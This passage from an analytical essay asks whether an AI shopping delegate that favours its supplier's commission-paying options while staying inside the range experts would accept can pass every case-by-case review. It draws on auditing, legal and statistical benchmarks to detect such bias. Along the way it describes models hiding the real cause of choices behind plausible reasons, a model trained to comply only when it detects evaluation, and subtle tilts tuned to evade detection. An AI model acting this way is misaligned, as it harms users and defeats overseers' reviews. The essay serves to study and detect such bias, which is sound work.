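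As in HealthBench, few judges were consistently severe or lenient. The U.S. Sentencing Commission notes in its summary of the study that some judges were lenient with drug traffickers and severe with white-collar offenders, while others did the reverse. That looks more like a difference of values than noise, and a later survey supports this. For *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981), interviewers put 16 invented cases to federal judges across the country. The facts of the case accounted for 45% of the variation in prison terms, and the judge's general severity for 21%. Most of the rest came from judges giving different weight to the same fact, above all to whether the crime was robbery or fraud.

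Clancy and colleagues also asked the judges what each sentence was for. In one case, a young man with no criminal record had pleaded guilty to helping in a bank robbery in which a victim was badly hurt. Of the judges who answered, 39% mainly wanted to deter other people, 25% to rehabilitate him, 18% to deter him, and the rest to punish him or keep him off the streets. The judges had the same facts but different aims, so rereading the file more carefully would not have brought them to agree.

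### What could narrow the range

Noise is the easiest part to reduce. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview, Sibony recommends collecting several judgments independently and averaging them. Suppose policy C is really worth £20 more to the tenant than D, and each broker estimates the difference with a random error whose standard deviation is £40. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the chance that the average of *n* brokers puts C ahead is

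*P* = Φ(20√*n* / 40)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. One broker gets the order right 69% of the time, and the average of 16 gets it right 98% of the time. The 16 would have to work separately, because a group that talks first tends to drift towards whoever speaks first. Sibony also says that people agree more when they compare two things than when they score each alone. A panel that ranks pairs of policies might therefore see differences that a panel marking each one as acceptable or not would miss.

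Averaging can't make up for information that all the brokers lack. If none of them knows that the tenant leaves her bicycle at the station, all 16 will make the same mistake. The HealthBench analysis is somewhat encouraging on this point. For a subset of conversations, physicians had separately recorded whether the uncertainty came from missing context or unclear wording, or from medicine having no settled answer. Graders split on 28.0% of cases where context was missing or the wording was unclear, 13.4% where the only uncertainty was in the medicine, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty.

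Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that closing gaps in information could reduce disagreement. The effect is real but small, since these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Borgohain and Mariathas also compared different conversations, rather than filling in the missing details and having physicians grade the same answers again. Conversations that lack context may also be harder to grade because the grader has to decide whether the AI model should have asked for more. Criteria about seeking context had the highest split rate of any group, at 30.0%.

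The finding about medical ambiguity concerns how physicians grade answers, not how they choose treatments. Two physicians can agree that an answer rightly calls the evidence unsettled and still treat the patient differently. So the finding does not show that real uncertainty leaves the range of defensible treatments unchanged, and the disagreement among McCulloch's doctors about anti-inflammatory drugs suggests otherwise.

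No physician graded the same HealthBench case twice, so the share of their disagreement that is noise is unknown. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-read breast biopsies with abnormal but non-cancerous cells and agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time. If physicians are similarly inconsistent when grading text, extra graders would help a good deal.

When experts disagree because their values differ, someone has to decide whose values count. For a criminal sentence, that is a public question, and one answer is to write guidelines. For contents insurance, the tenant can decide by saying whether she would rather save £30 or have a quick payout. Brokers with different approaches can then work to her priorities, and several policies that were defensible for tenants in general may no longer be defensible for her. A true tie between options is the only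 cause of a range of defensible choices that averaging, information or instruction cannot remove.

### Whether favouring the supplier among equals does any harm

A supplier could defend a biased delegate as follows. Experienced brokers have looked at five policies and cannot say that any is better for the tenant than the others, and the delegate has to buy one. If it buys the one that pays a commission, the supplier gains, the tenant loses nothing, and the commission may help keep the service free.

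This is correct when the five policies really are tied. If two brands sell the same policy at the same price, the delegate's choice between them affects neither the tenant's cover nor her bank balance. Some legal rules treat a hidden commission as a wrong even when it does no harm, but that is a separate complaint.

The defence also works for a single choice between options on a par. Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, roughly agrees with the philosopher Joshua Gert that it is rational to choose either. But an option can be on a par with one alternative and still be worse than another. Suppose the affiliated insurer sells a policy for £150 directly and for £160 through the delegate. Both versions could be on a par with a quite different policy from another company, just as the pie was on a par with the sorbet with or without cream. A panel that compares the £160 version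 only with the other company's policy will miss that the same policy was available for £10 less.

In larger decisions, a biased delegate can also take away a choice that belongs to the person it acts for, though hardly anyone would feel this about contents insurance. Chang thinks that when reasons don't settle which option to choose, a person can settle the matter by committing herself to one of them. One of her examples is a patient who must choose between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches. If neither is better, the choice is the patient's to make, and a delegate that chooses based on commission has taken it from her.

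The defence fails because the panel's inability to tell which option is best does not show that no best option exists. Two policies tie only if they are equally good for the tenant, whether or not the panel can tell them apart. In the averaging example, any one of the 16 brokers alone might well have called C and D too close to separate, despite the £20 difference. Insurance policies differ in price, cover and speed of payment, so it would be surprising if many of them were exactly equal for one tenant. Most of the apparent ties in her case are probably differences that nobody has measured.

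The cost of the bias to the user depends on how well the delegate can judge the options. In the example of 50 decisions a year, the affiliated option is equally likely to be any of the five, from the best to the one worth £40 less, so a delegate that always picks it loses her £20 per decision on average. An honest delegate that could judge the options no better than the panel would have to pick among the five at random, and would also lose her £20 on average. Under these assumptions, the bias costs her nothing if the delegate's judgment is no better than the panel's.

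An honest delegate that could see all the values would always pick the best option and lose her nothing, so bias in a delegate with that ability costs her the full £20. If the delegate could rule out only the two worst options, an honest choice among the other three would lose her £10 on average, and bias would cost her the remaining £10. These figures assume that the affiliated option is no worse than the others on average. If insurers recover their commissions through higher premiums, even a delegate that can't see any of the values will do harm by favouring the affiliated option.

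A delegate may well have more information than the panel. It can read all thirty policies in full and check them against the tenant's past claims, her emails and the places she takes her bicycle, while a broker on the panel may have ten minutes and a summary. Giving the panel the same material would narrow the gap, provided that someone other than the delegate selects it. The better the delegate is at the job, the more its bias can harm the user, and the harder that bias is to notice for a panel with ordinary human information.

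## The argument that a biased delegate can pass every review

A delegate has in-range bias if it tilts systematically towards options that favour its supplier but never picks one outside the defensible range. The argument that such a delegate can pass every review has five premises:

1. The panel certifies only that a choice lies inside the defensible range.
2. The range often contains several options that are worth different amounts to the user.
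3. An affiliated option is often one of them.
4. The delegate can recognise which options are inside the range, and can give a reason for each that a respectable expert might give.
5. The panel has no other evidence about what drove the choice.

Suppose that a delegate picks the affiliated option whenever it is inside the range, and otherwise picks the best option in the range for the user. The panel finds every choice acceptable. A good broker could have written the reasons on file, and the panel has nothing else to examine, so it passes the delegate each time. But another option in the range was often worth more to the user, and the differences add up. The delegate can therefore favour its supplier at the user's expense for years and still pass every review.

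The argument gives no reason to think that any particular delegate is biased, and it would be just as sound if every supplier were scrupulous. It also leaves open whether some other method could expose the bias, since the last premise is only that the panel isn't using one.

Most parts of the argument predate AI delegates. Economists use the term credence goods for services, such as car repairs and medical treatment, whose quality customers often cannot verify even after paying for them. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reviews some fifteen years of research on how sellers exploit this. Bester and Dahm, in *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation*, point out that experts who sell the service they recommend can give bad advice for their own gain "and remain undetected". But the customer who fails to detect it in their account is uninformed.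 Brokers know about insurance, so the argument also has to explain why experts would miss the bias.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Pegram v. Herdrich* (2000) comes closest to an explanation. The case concerned Carle, a health maintenance organisation (HMO), which provided medical care to its members for a subscription. Its doctors owned it and each year shared the subscription income left after the costs of care. One of them, Dr Pegram, wrongly decided that a patient named Herdrich did not need immediate treatment. Herdrich argued that doctors who profit from withholding care cannot act solely in their patients' interests, as federal law requires of fiduciaries who run employee benefit plans.

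The court replied that any HMO would defend itself by saying that its doctor had acted for good medical reasons. Judges would then have to ask what reasonable doctors customarily do, so a claim of disloyalty would "boil down to a malpractice claim". The court was interpreting a single statute and had other grounds for rejecting Herdrich's case, including Congress's long support for HMOs. It also accepted that a doctor who withheld treatment solely to benefit the HMO would breach a fiduciary duty. But its point about proof also applies to the tenant's panel. If the brokers can investigate the delegate's reasons for choosing a policy only by asking whether a good broker might have chosen it, they will learn whether the delegate was careful but not whether it was loyal.

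### What the panel certifies

A panel can go beyond range review. American stockbrokers used to work under a similar rule, which required them to recommend only "suitable" investments. Angel and McCabe's *Ethical Standards for Stockbrokers* calls this "a fairly weak standard". In 2019 the Securities and Exchange Commission went further with *Regulation Best Interest*, which requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. The tenant could likewise ask her panel which policy was best for her.

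The brokers may be unable to tell her which policy is best. If three schools of brokers name three different policies, the panel can fail the delegate only by preferring one school to the others. If the panel accepts all three policies, it is doing range review again, even though it claims to require the best option. Requiring the best option helps more when experts agree on part of the ranking. If every school puts policy A above policy B, the panel can reject B whenever A was available, and each such agreement leaves fewer policies that a biased delegate can choose without failing review.

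Some evidence suggests that people do better when an expert looks at their case more closely. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite a finding by Domenighetti that people with a doctor in the family are much less likely to have surgery. The relative presumably asks whether the operation is a good idea for this patient, not just whether some surgeon would perform it. But doctors' families may differ from other families in their health or attitude to surgery, so the relative's advice may not explain the whole difference.

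### Whether a worse option that pays is usually on offer

Sellers often earn more from products that are worse for the customer. Egan (2019), in *Brokers versus Retail Investors*, studied convertible bonds, which investors can exchange for shares. Cheap and expensive versions of otherwise identical bonds were on sale at the same time, and brokers typically earned twice the fees for selling the expensive version. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe an audit in India in which life insurance agents recommended suitable products as little as 5% of the time and often steered customers towards products that paid higher commissions. They also cite data from Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, in which doctors supplied more of a service when it paid better, particularly if they had wide discretion over whether to provide it.

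The Medicare result supports the argument best, because it suggests that money influences professionals most where professional opinion leaves them the most room. The evidence on bonds and life insurance supports it less well. No respectable adviser would choose the expensive bond over an otherwise identical cheaper one, so a panel that saw both would fail the broker, and it would also fail the agent who sold an unsuitable life policy. Range review can therefore catch a good deal of crude commercial bias. If commissions came only from products that no expert would accept, a biased delegate would have to forgo the commissions or fail the review.

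But even crude bias can be hard to classify. In a Swiss field experiment that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe, a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 dentists, and 50 of them recommended some. The researchers counted all 50 recommendations as unnecessary. However, 50 dentists in 180 is a far larger share of a profession than the eleven spinal surgeons in De Freitas, and a panel that included a few of those dentists might have called the treatment defensible. The panel would then have to apply Bolitho and ask whether the dentists' reasoning stood up.

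A supplier can also choose its business partners. If it signs commission deals with insurers whose policies respectable brokers already recommend, the defensible choices will often include a policy that pays it a commission. It may choose such insurers for honest reasons, such as not wanting to sell people bad insurance.

Exact ties, in which favouring the supplier does the user no harm, are probably rare. Delegates can choose badly among options of unequal value even when no seller has interfered. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) gave AI agents a fixed pool of 200 options at widely varying prices, and found that an agent could work against a user's economic interests even when instructed to serve them.

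### Whether the delegate can recognise the range and explain its choice

*Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* (Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda, 2026) tested four AI models from 2025 on 81 multiple-choice questions about early breast cancer. Between 61 and 69 specialists had voted on each question at the 2025 St. Gallen International Breast Cancer Conference, which focuses on cases where the evidence is unclear. The models chose the specialists' most popular answer 54–64% of the time, compared with about 30% for random guessing. On questions with at least three possible answers, they chose one of the two most popular 77–89% of the time.

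These figures probably understate how often the models were inside the defensible range, since an answer that came third in the vote could still have a respectable body of opinion behind it. The researchers also asked each model for its best answer, and a delegate that needed only an acceptable one would have an easier task.

There is also evidence that a model can learn how widely expert opinion varies. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5's ratings of code had nearly the same distribution as human experts' ratings on every criterion except commenting. The open models compared had heavily skewed ratings.

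Other results count against the premise. Oseledchyk and colleagues found gaps in the models' knowledge on 18 of the 81 questions (22%). For example, models inferred that an immune therapy would work after surgery because it had worked before surgery, although trials of its use after surgery had already failed. İyigün, Dünki and colleagues, in *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery*, compared models with an expert consensus on what studies of this surgery should report. The models ranked the items in roughly the right order, but they approved items too readily and could not reliably separate those that experts endorsed from those they disputed. A delegate with this fault would overestimate the range of defensible choices.

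Even a low error rate matters over many reviews. If a delegate, biased or loyal, leaves the range by mistake in 1% of its decisions, it has about a 61% chance of passing 50 reviews in a row (0.99⁵⁰). At a 5% error rate, the chance is about 8%.

A biased delegate can protect itself by picking the affiliated policy only when several schools of brokers would clearly accept it, and buying the user the best policy in doubtful cases. The supplier would lose some commission, but the delegate would fail fewer reviews. When it did fail, the panel would learn little about its loyalty, because a loyal delegate with the same gaps in its knowledge would make the same mistakes.

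Giving a suitable reason seems easier than finding the edge of the range of defensible choices. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026) tested twelve mostly older models by asking them to choose among five invented hotels, with each hotel's rating, price, position in the list and other details varied randomly. The models showed a preference for the first hotel in the list worth about $12 a night, although position had nothing to do with quality, and they did not give position as a reason. They did cite the hotel's brand, which had almost no influence on their choices. Their reasons were still somewhat informative, since the correlation between the factors they named and the factors that influenced their choices ranged from 0.59 to 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match.

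Models can omit the real cause of an answer even from the step-by-step reasoning they write beforehand. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment by Turpin and colleagues, who reordered the possible answers to point towards one of them. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that answer and never mentioned the ordering. When the ordering pointed to a wrong answer, they argued for it in detail. A commission could affect a delegate's choice in the same way, and the tenant's file would cite low excesses and good cover for bicycles without mentioning the commission.

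These models can give misleading explanations without having been trained to deceive. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) distinguishes a plausible explanation, which convinces its reader, from a faithful one, which identifies what produced the decision. It notes that after an experimenter secretly switches the outcome of a choice, people also give convincing reasons for the option they didn't choose. A panel questioning a human broker about a commission would face a similar problem, even if the broker answered sincerely.

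### What else the panel could examine

The assumption that the panel has no other evidence is the easiest to challenge, because the panel can ask for some. Asking can help a lot, even when the user has no expertise. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that ten open models recommended a sponsored option 46.9% of the time on average. When the user's message included a short request to compare the options, the average fell to 1.0%. The same request cut GPT-4o's rate from 45% to zero.

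This worked on models that favoured sponsors because of an operator's instructions, in cases where the sponsored flight cost about twice as much as the alternative. A comparison makes such a price difference obvious, but it doesn't show a broker whether saving £30 on the premium is worth a slower payout. If the bias came from training, it might also affect how the delegate filled in the table, for instance by playing down the affiliated insurer's weak points.

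The panel could ask to see the supplier's commission agreements. In Pegram, the Supreme Court imagined a benefit plan that paid its administrators a bonus for turning down every tenth claimant. It thought an administrator who took the bonus would find it difficult to answer a charge of disloyalty. The agreements would show the brokers which choices to worry about, but not whether the commission had changed any of them.

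*Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) is about detecting motivated reasoning from a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer. A panel could use such a method only if the supplier gave it access to the model. Few brokers could arrange that access or would know how to use it.

Finally, reviewers can judge many decisions together. FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, requires brokers who control a customer's account to have a reasonable basis for believing that a series of trades is not excessive and unsuitable taken together, even if each trade is suitable in isolation. That rule deals with excessive trading. To find bias within the range of defensible choices, a panel would also need to know roughly how often a loyal delegate would have picked the affiliated option.

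The premise is therefore true of a panel that reviews files one at a time and sees only the delegate's choice and reasons for each. Many professional reviews work this way, but they don't have to.

### What the bias costs the user

In the example of 50 decisions a year, the affiliated option is equally likely to be the best of the five acceptable options or to be worth £10, £20, £30 or £40 less to the user than the best one. A delegate that always picks it passes all 50 reviews and costs her an average of £20 per decision, or £1,000 over the year. The standard deviation of the loss is about £14 for a single decision and about £100 for 50 independent ones, so she loses between £800 and £1,200 in roughly 19 years out of 20. The affiliated option is the best one in about ten of the 50 decisions, and a friend who checked one purchase in detail might well pick one of those ten and find no loss.

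The bias costs her the full £1,000 only if a loyal delegate would always have found the best of the five options. Her loss shrinks as the options become harder for a loyal delegate to tell apart.

The total also depends on how fully the premises hold. The table below changes one assumption at a time. In every row, the delegate buys the best option for the user whenever it cannot safely buy the affiliated one, so it passes all 50 reviews.

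| Assumption | Average loss per year |
|---|---|
| The affiliated option is always in the range and equally likely to have any rank | £1,000 |
| The affiliated option is in the range in only 20 of the 50 decisions | £400 |
| The panel can recognise and reject the two worst options | £300 |
| The affiliated option is always one of the three worst | £1,500 |
| The affiliated option is always the worst | £2,000 |

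The £300 figure shows how much a slightly sharper panel could achieve. With that panel, the biased delegate can buy the affiliated option in only three out of five decisions, costing the user an average of £10 each time. The panel still cannot identify the best option, but it removes 70% of the loss. If insurers recover commissions through higher prices, though, the lower rows of the table may be more accurate.

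### How far fifty passes should reassure the user

Most people would trust a delegate more after it had passed 50 reviews. Whether they should depends on how often a biased delegate would have failed. Suppose that the user initially thinks there is a probability *p* that her delegate is biased. Let *b* be the chance that a biased delegate passes a single review and *l* the chance that a loyal one does, and assume that the results are independent. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the delegate is biased after *n* passes in a row are

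*p* / (1 − *p*) × (*b* / *l*)ⁿ

A 10% suspicion corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. If biased and loyal delegates both always pass, *b* and *l* are both 1, so the last factor is 1 and the odds remain 1 to 9. The suspicion is still 10% after 50 passes, or after 5,000. A surgeon's 50 successful operations are reassuring because a bad surgeon would probably have had some failures, but a biased delegate that stays inside the range passes every review.

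This calculation applies only to in-range bias, and a user will usually worry about cruder kinds as well. Suppose she divides her 10% suspicion equally between in-range bias and crude bias. Loyal delegates and those with in-range bias pass every review, while a crudely biased delegate fails one in ten. The crudely biased delegate has only about a 0.5% chance of passing 50 reviews in a row, so 50 passes almost rule it out and reduce her total suspicion to about 5.3%. More reviews will barely reduce it, because nearly all the remaining suspicion concerns bias that reviews cannot detect.

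Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the general principle that if two hypotheses about an AI system predict exactly the same distribution of observations, no rule that relies on those observations can tell them apart. He is mainly concerned with systems that behave differently when they detect a test. To show that this can happen, he trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt clearly signalled an evaluation and to diverge when the signals were less explicit. He stresses that behavioural tests can still reveal violations and failures within the conditions they cover.

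A delegate with in-range bias doesn't need to know when it is being tested. It can buy the affiliated policy whether or not a panel will read the file, so surprise inspections would achieve no more than announced ones. But its everyday purchases are as revealing as those it makes under test, so a reviewer with a better way to analyse them would have plenty of material.

### When the delegate knows more than the panel

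So far the loyal delegate has always passed. But a delegate that knows more than the panel may sometimes find an option that is better for the user than anything in the defensible range. For example, it might learn from the tenant's emails that she plans to move out in six weeks, and buy an expensive policy that she can cancel at any time. A panel that had not seen the emails might find that no respectable broker would recommend the policy. Showing the brokers the emails would solve the problem here, but it is harder to solve when the delegate has noticed something about the options that experts in general do not yet understand.

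The best-known example comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Hassabis (2026), who runs the company, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was so unconventional that professional commentators first thought it was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, he writes, the stone from that move was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of the move being used at 1 in 10,000. A panel of professionals reviewing it at the time might well have failed it.

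The result of a Go game soon shows who was right, so the commentators could revise their opinion of move 37 that afternoon. A panel of brokers might never have reason to revise their opinion of the tenant's policy, because she may never make a claim, and even if she does, one claim will not show whether the policy was a good choice.

In Oseledchyk and colleagues' study, a single oncologist judged that on eight of the 81 breast cancer questions, models had supported an option that was consistent with the evidence but underweighted by the specialists. In some cases, models recommended leaving out radiotherapy to the armpit when only isolated tumour cells remained, in line with an American guideline. But the options were on the ballot, and some specialists may have voted for them, so they could already have been inside the defensible range. The result shows that a model can sometimes improve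 on the majority's choice, which is less than AlphaGo did.

If review sometimes rejects choices that are better than the experts' own, a perfect record becomes a reason for suspicion. Suppose a loyal delegate passes 95% of reviews, because one time in twenty it finds something better outside the range, while a biased delegate stays inside the range and always passes. The chance that the loyal delegate passes 50 times in a row is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%, so 50 straight passes are about 13 times as likely from the biased delegate. If the probability of bias was 10% before the reviews (odds of 1 to 9), it is about 59% after them (odds of about 13 to 9). It first exceeds 50% at the 43rd straight pass.

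Incompetence does not change this result if it affects both delegates equally. If each also makes a careless mistake in 5% of its decisions, both are less likely to pass 50 reviews in a row, but the ratio between their chances of passing stays the same. The result does depend on the loyal delegate being willing to fail a review when a better choice lies outside the range. A supplier that wants good reviews may train every delegate to stay inside the range. Loyal and biased delegates then both pass every time, and the suspicion stays at 10%. The loyal delegate's user also loses the better choices. If there are 2.5 a year, each worth £20 more to her than the best option in the range, she loses £50 a year.

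Human professionals already face some of this pressure. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, explains in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* that doctors can protect themselves from liability by following the standard of care. This may discourage them from relying on a correct AI recommendation that departs from that standard.

Reviewers may also reject good choices because they see the AI's answer before forming their own. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that people who disagree with correct AI advice do not adopt it often enough. It tested a procedure in which a person and an AI system decide independently and a tiebreaker settles any disagreement. The tiebreaker frequently sided with the AI when the AI was right, and the procedure made better use of correct AI decisions than giving people the advice directly. A panel could use this procedure by having one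 broker choose a policy before seeing the delegate's choice, then having a second broker decide between the two policies if they differ. That might prevent the rejection of some good but unusual purchases. It would do less about in-range bias, because the second broker could have defensible reasons for siding with an affiliated policy.

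## Whether a pattern over many decisions reveals the bias

The main reply to the argument that a biased delegate can pass every review is that the pattern across its choices may be indefensible even if each choice is defensible. If the tenant's delegate buys the affiliated policy once, her brokers learn almost nothing about its loyalty. But if it picks the affiliated option in all 50 of the year's decisions, they will not believe that this option happened to suit her best every time.

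To detect bias from a pattern of decisions, reviewers need to know what a delegate with no stake in the outcome would have chosen, or how often it would have chosen the affiliated option. Without this neutral benchmark, they cannot tell whether 15 affiliated choices out of 50 are too many.

### How auditors check reasonable estimates for bias

Auditors have a written rule for a very similar problem. Company accounts include many estimates, such as the cost of future warranty repairs or the share of customers who will never pay their bills. Honest accountants can arrive at different figures, and managers may prefer the ones that raise profits. The rule is in *AS 2810*, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the standards for auditing companies listed in the United States.

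Paragraph .13 of the standard works much like range review. If the evidence supports a range of reasonable estimates and the company's figure lies inside it, the auditor ordinarily does not treat the figure as a misstatement, even if the evidence best supports a different figure. If the company's figure lies outside the range, the auditor counts only the difference between it and the nearest reasonable estimate as a misstatement.

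Paragraph .27 covers the estimates as a group. Even if each estimate is reasonable, the auditor should consider whether management is biased when the differences between the estimates and the best-supported figures increase earnings or increase a loss. The figures below are invented to show how this works.

| Expected cost | Reasonable range | Best-supported figure | Company's figure | Added to profit |
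|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty repairs | $8–12 million | $10 million | $8.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Unpaid bills | $4–6 million | $5 million | $4.2 million | $0.8 million |
| Unsellable stock | $2–4 million | $3 million | $2.3 million | $0.7 million |

All three of the company's figures pass under paragraph .13, but together they add $3 million to profit compared with the best-supported figures. An auditor who knew only the ranges could not have calculated that total.

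Auditors should also look for swings from year to year. If a company's estimates sat at one end of their ranges last year and sit at the other end this year, managers may be using them to smooth out good and bad results. An auditor who finds bias has to evaluate whether its effect, added to any uncorrected errors, makes the accounts materially wrong, and whether the risk of fraud is higher than the audit team had assumed. The standard for audits of periods beginning in 1989, which the PCAOB keeps on its website, already required an auditor who found that every difference increased income to reconsider the estimates as a whole.

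The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025) describes how auditors can test an estimate by examining the company's method, calculating an expected figure independently, or waiting for later events to show the true figure. The board's staff warn that auditors may anchor on management's number and give too much weight to evidence that confirms it. In inspections of firms that audit smaller companies, the staff have found that some auditors did little more than ask questions and redo the company's arithmetic, so they never formed their own view of the estimate even though the rule was clear.

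A warranty cost is a single number, so an auditor can measure how far the company's figure is from the best-supported one. The tenant's brokers have a harder job in this respect because they have no single figure to compare, but they can estimate the neutral rate without agreeing on the best policy for any one tenant. Suppose brokers who receive no commission each choose a policy for a sample of tenants, without seeing what the delegate bought. The share of their choices that go to the affiliated insurer is their estimate. If that share is 20% of 1,000 independent choices, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points either way, however much the brokers disagree about individual tenants.

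### How many decisions it takes

In the example of 50 decisions a year, a neutral delegate picks the affiliated option 20% of the time, whether it always finds the best of the five acceptable options or cannot tell them apart and picks at random.

A delegate that always picks the affiliated option can be detected after only a few decisions. A neutral delegate would pick that option 20% of the time, so the chance of it doing so three times in a row is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The delegate that cost its user £1,000 a year while passing all 50 reviews would look suspicious within a month to anyone who knew the neutral rate and counted its choices.

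A subtler tilt takes longer to find. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in a statistics handbook from the US standards agency, has a formula for the number of decisions needed. If the neutral rate is *p*₀ and the biased delegate's rate is *p*₁, the number is

*n* = [ (1.96 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀) ]²

The 1.96 sets the test to raise a false alarm about a neutral delegate 5% of the time, counting alarms in both directions. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it detects a biased delegate four times out of five. The table applies the formula to several rates. Its loss figures are based on the assumption that a loyal delegate would always find the best option, so each extra affiliated choice costs the user £25 on average.

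| How often the delegate picks the affiliated option | User's average loss per year | Decisions needed | Years of one user's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | £250 | 36 | 0.7 |
| 30% | £125 | 137 | 2.7 |
| 25% | £62.50 | 528 | 11 |
| 22% | £25 | about 3,200 | 64 |

Halving the tilt halves the user's loss but roughly quadruples the number of decisions a reviewer needs to detect it. A supplier that wants to avoid detection can therefore reduce the reviewer's evidence by a much larger proportion than it reduces its own gain.

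One year of one user's records is weak evidence of bias unless the bias is large. With 50 decisions, the test flags a delegate for favouring the supplier if it picks the affiliated option at least 17 times. A delegate that picks it 30% of the time would be flagged in only about one year in three. A flag also doesn't prove bias. Suppose the user initially thinks there is a 10% chance that her delegate is biased, and that a biased delegate would pick the affiliated option 30% of the time. Seventeen affiliated choices out of 50 are about 12 times as likely from the biased delegate as from a neutral one, so that result would raise her estimate to about 57%.

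A reviewer can gather enough decisions much sooner by pooling users' records. If the same delegate serves many people and has the same tilt with all of them, 64 users produce the necessary 3,200 decisions in one year. With 10,000 users, a reviewer could detect a tilt of less than 0.2 percentage points. A loss of £25 a year may not bother one tenant, but it comes to £25 million across a million users. These calculations assume independent decisions, but tenants who buy insurance in the same week choose from much the same policies, so in practice a reviewer would need more decisions.

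### When nobody is sure of the neutral rate

The formula treats the neutral rate as a known figure. Suppose reviewers know only that it lies between 15% and 25%. If the delegate picks the affiliated option 22% of the time, the tilt, which is the observed rate minus the neutral rate, could be from +7 points to −3 points. Examining more decisions would let reviewers measure the 22% more precisely but would not narrow the range of possible neutral rates. If the neutral rate is uncertain by five points either way, no number of decisions can reveal a two-point tilt. If the true neutral rate is 15%, a supplier could add ten points and stay within the range reviewers consider innocent.

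A large sample can also mislead reviewers who are too sure of their benchmark. A delegate might give slightly more weight to fast payouts than the brokers do, and the affiliated insurer might be one that pays quickly. The delegate would then recommend that insurer slightly more often than the brokers do. Over half a million decisions, the difference would be statistically significant even though no commission caused it.

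The parties disputed this kind of benchmark in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), a racial discrimination case before the U.S. Supreme Court. The federal government had sued a school district near St. Louis over its teacher hiring. Principals had almost unlimited discretion to hire the most competent applicant, and they gave weight to qualities such as poise and personality, so most individual hires would have been easy to defend. The trial court reviewed 55 rejected black applicants and found no proof of discrimination against any of them, but an appeals court found proof for 16.

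Over two school years the district hired 405 new teachers, of whom 15 were black. The government compared this with the city and county of St. Louis, where 15.4% of teachers were black. The district wanted to leave out the city, which had a policy of trying to keep its teaching staff 50% black. In the county alone, the figure was 5.7%. The Court treated a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as grounds for suspicion. Neutral hiring would have produced about 62 black teachers by the government's benchmark, a gap of more than six standard deviations, and about 23 by the district's, a gap of less than two.

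The Court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide which comparison was right. Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought it fair to assume that the true benchmark lay between the two and that neutral hiring would have produced perhaps 30 or 40 black teachers. The Court also said that data on who had applied would be very relevant. The equivalent for a delegate is a record of the options open to it in each decision. If the affiliated insurer offers cover in only half of the cases, reviewers should not expect the delegate to choose it in the other half.

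### Human professionals who stood to gain

Economists and medical researchers have looked for similar patterns in people's work, using several kinds of benchmark. One is how professionals act when the interests at stake are their own. An estate agent who earns 1.5% of the sale price gains only £150 by holding out for another £10,000, while most of the rest goes to the client. The agent may therefore advise the client to accept an early offer, and such advice is usually easy to defend. When agents sell their own homes, they keep the whole gain. Levitt and Syverson (2008) found that agents' own homes sold for more than similar homes owned by clients.

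Liu, Nowak and Smith repeated the comparison in Atlanta and Phoenix in *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?* (2018) and at first found a premium of 3–4%, close to the earlier result. They then used a statistical method to select about 600 words and phrases in each city from the written descriptions in property listings. When they added this information to the comparison, the premium fell to 1.7% in Phoenix and was no longer statistically significant in Atlanta. Agents' own homes were more likely to have improvements such as new paint and new appliances. Levitt and Syverson had used a list of 61 words and phrases and warned that agents might live in houses whose attractions were hard to measure.

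Much of the apparent disloyalty was therefore a difference between the houses. But the correction may go too far. If agents repaint their own homes before selling but don't suggest it to their clients, the new paint is part of the better service they give themselves, and adjusting for it hides some of the bias.

American workplace retirement plans, known as 401(k)s, provide a better benchmark. Employees choose from a menu of investment funds, which the fund company running the plan often helps to set and may fill partly with its own funds. Pool, Sialm and Stefanescu (2015), in *It Pays to Set the Menu*, collected the menus of 2,494 plans between 1998 and 2009. The same fund often appeared both in plans run by its own company and in plans run by other companies, so they could compare its treatment in each.

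Among funds in the worst tenth for performance over the previous three years, plans removed 25.5% a year when another company ran the menu, but 13.7% when the fund's own company ran it. Among funds in the best tenth, the rate was about 15% in both cases. The results were similar when Pool and colleagues compared only funds that appeared on both kinds of menu at the same time, so differences between the funds do not explain the gap.

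Accurate private information does not explain why companies kept their own poorly performing funds on their menus. Pool and colleagues followed these funds and found that they lagged by about 3.96% over the next year, after adjustment for risk and investment style. The 25.5% benchmark may be higher than the removal rate in a plan run by someone with no stake, because removing a rival's fund can make room for one of the company's own.

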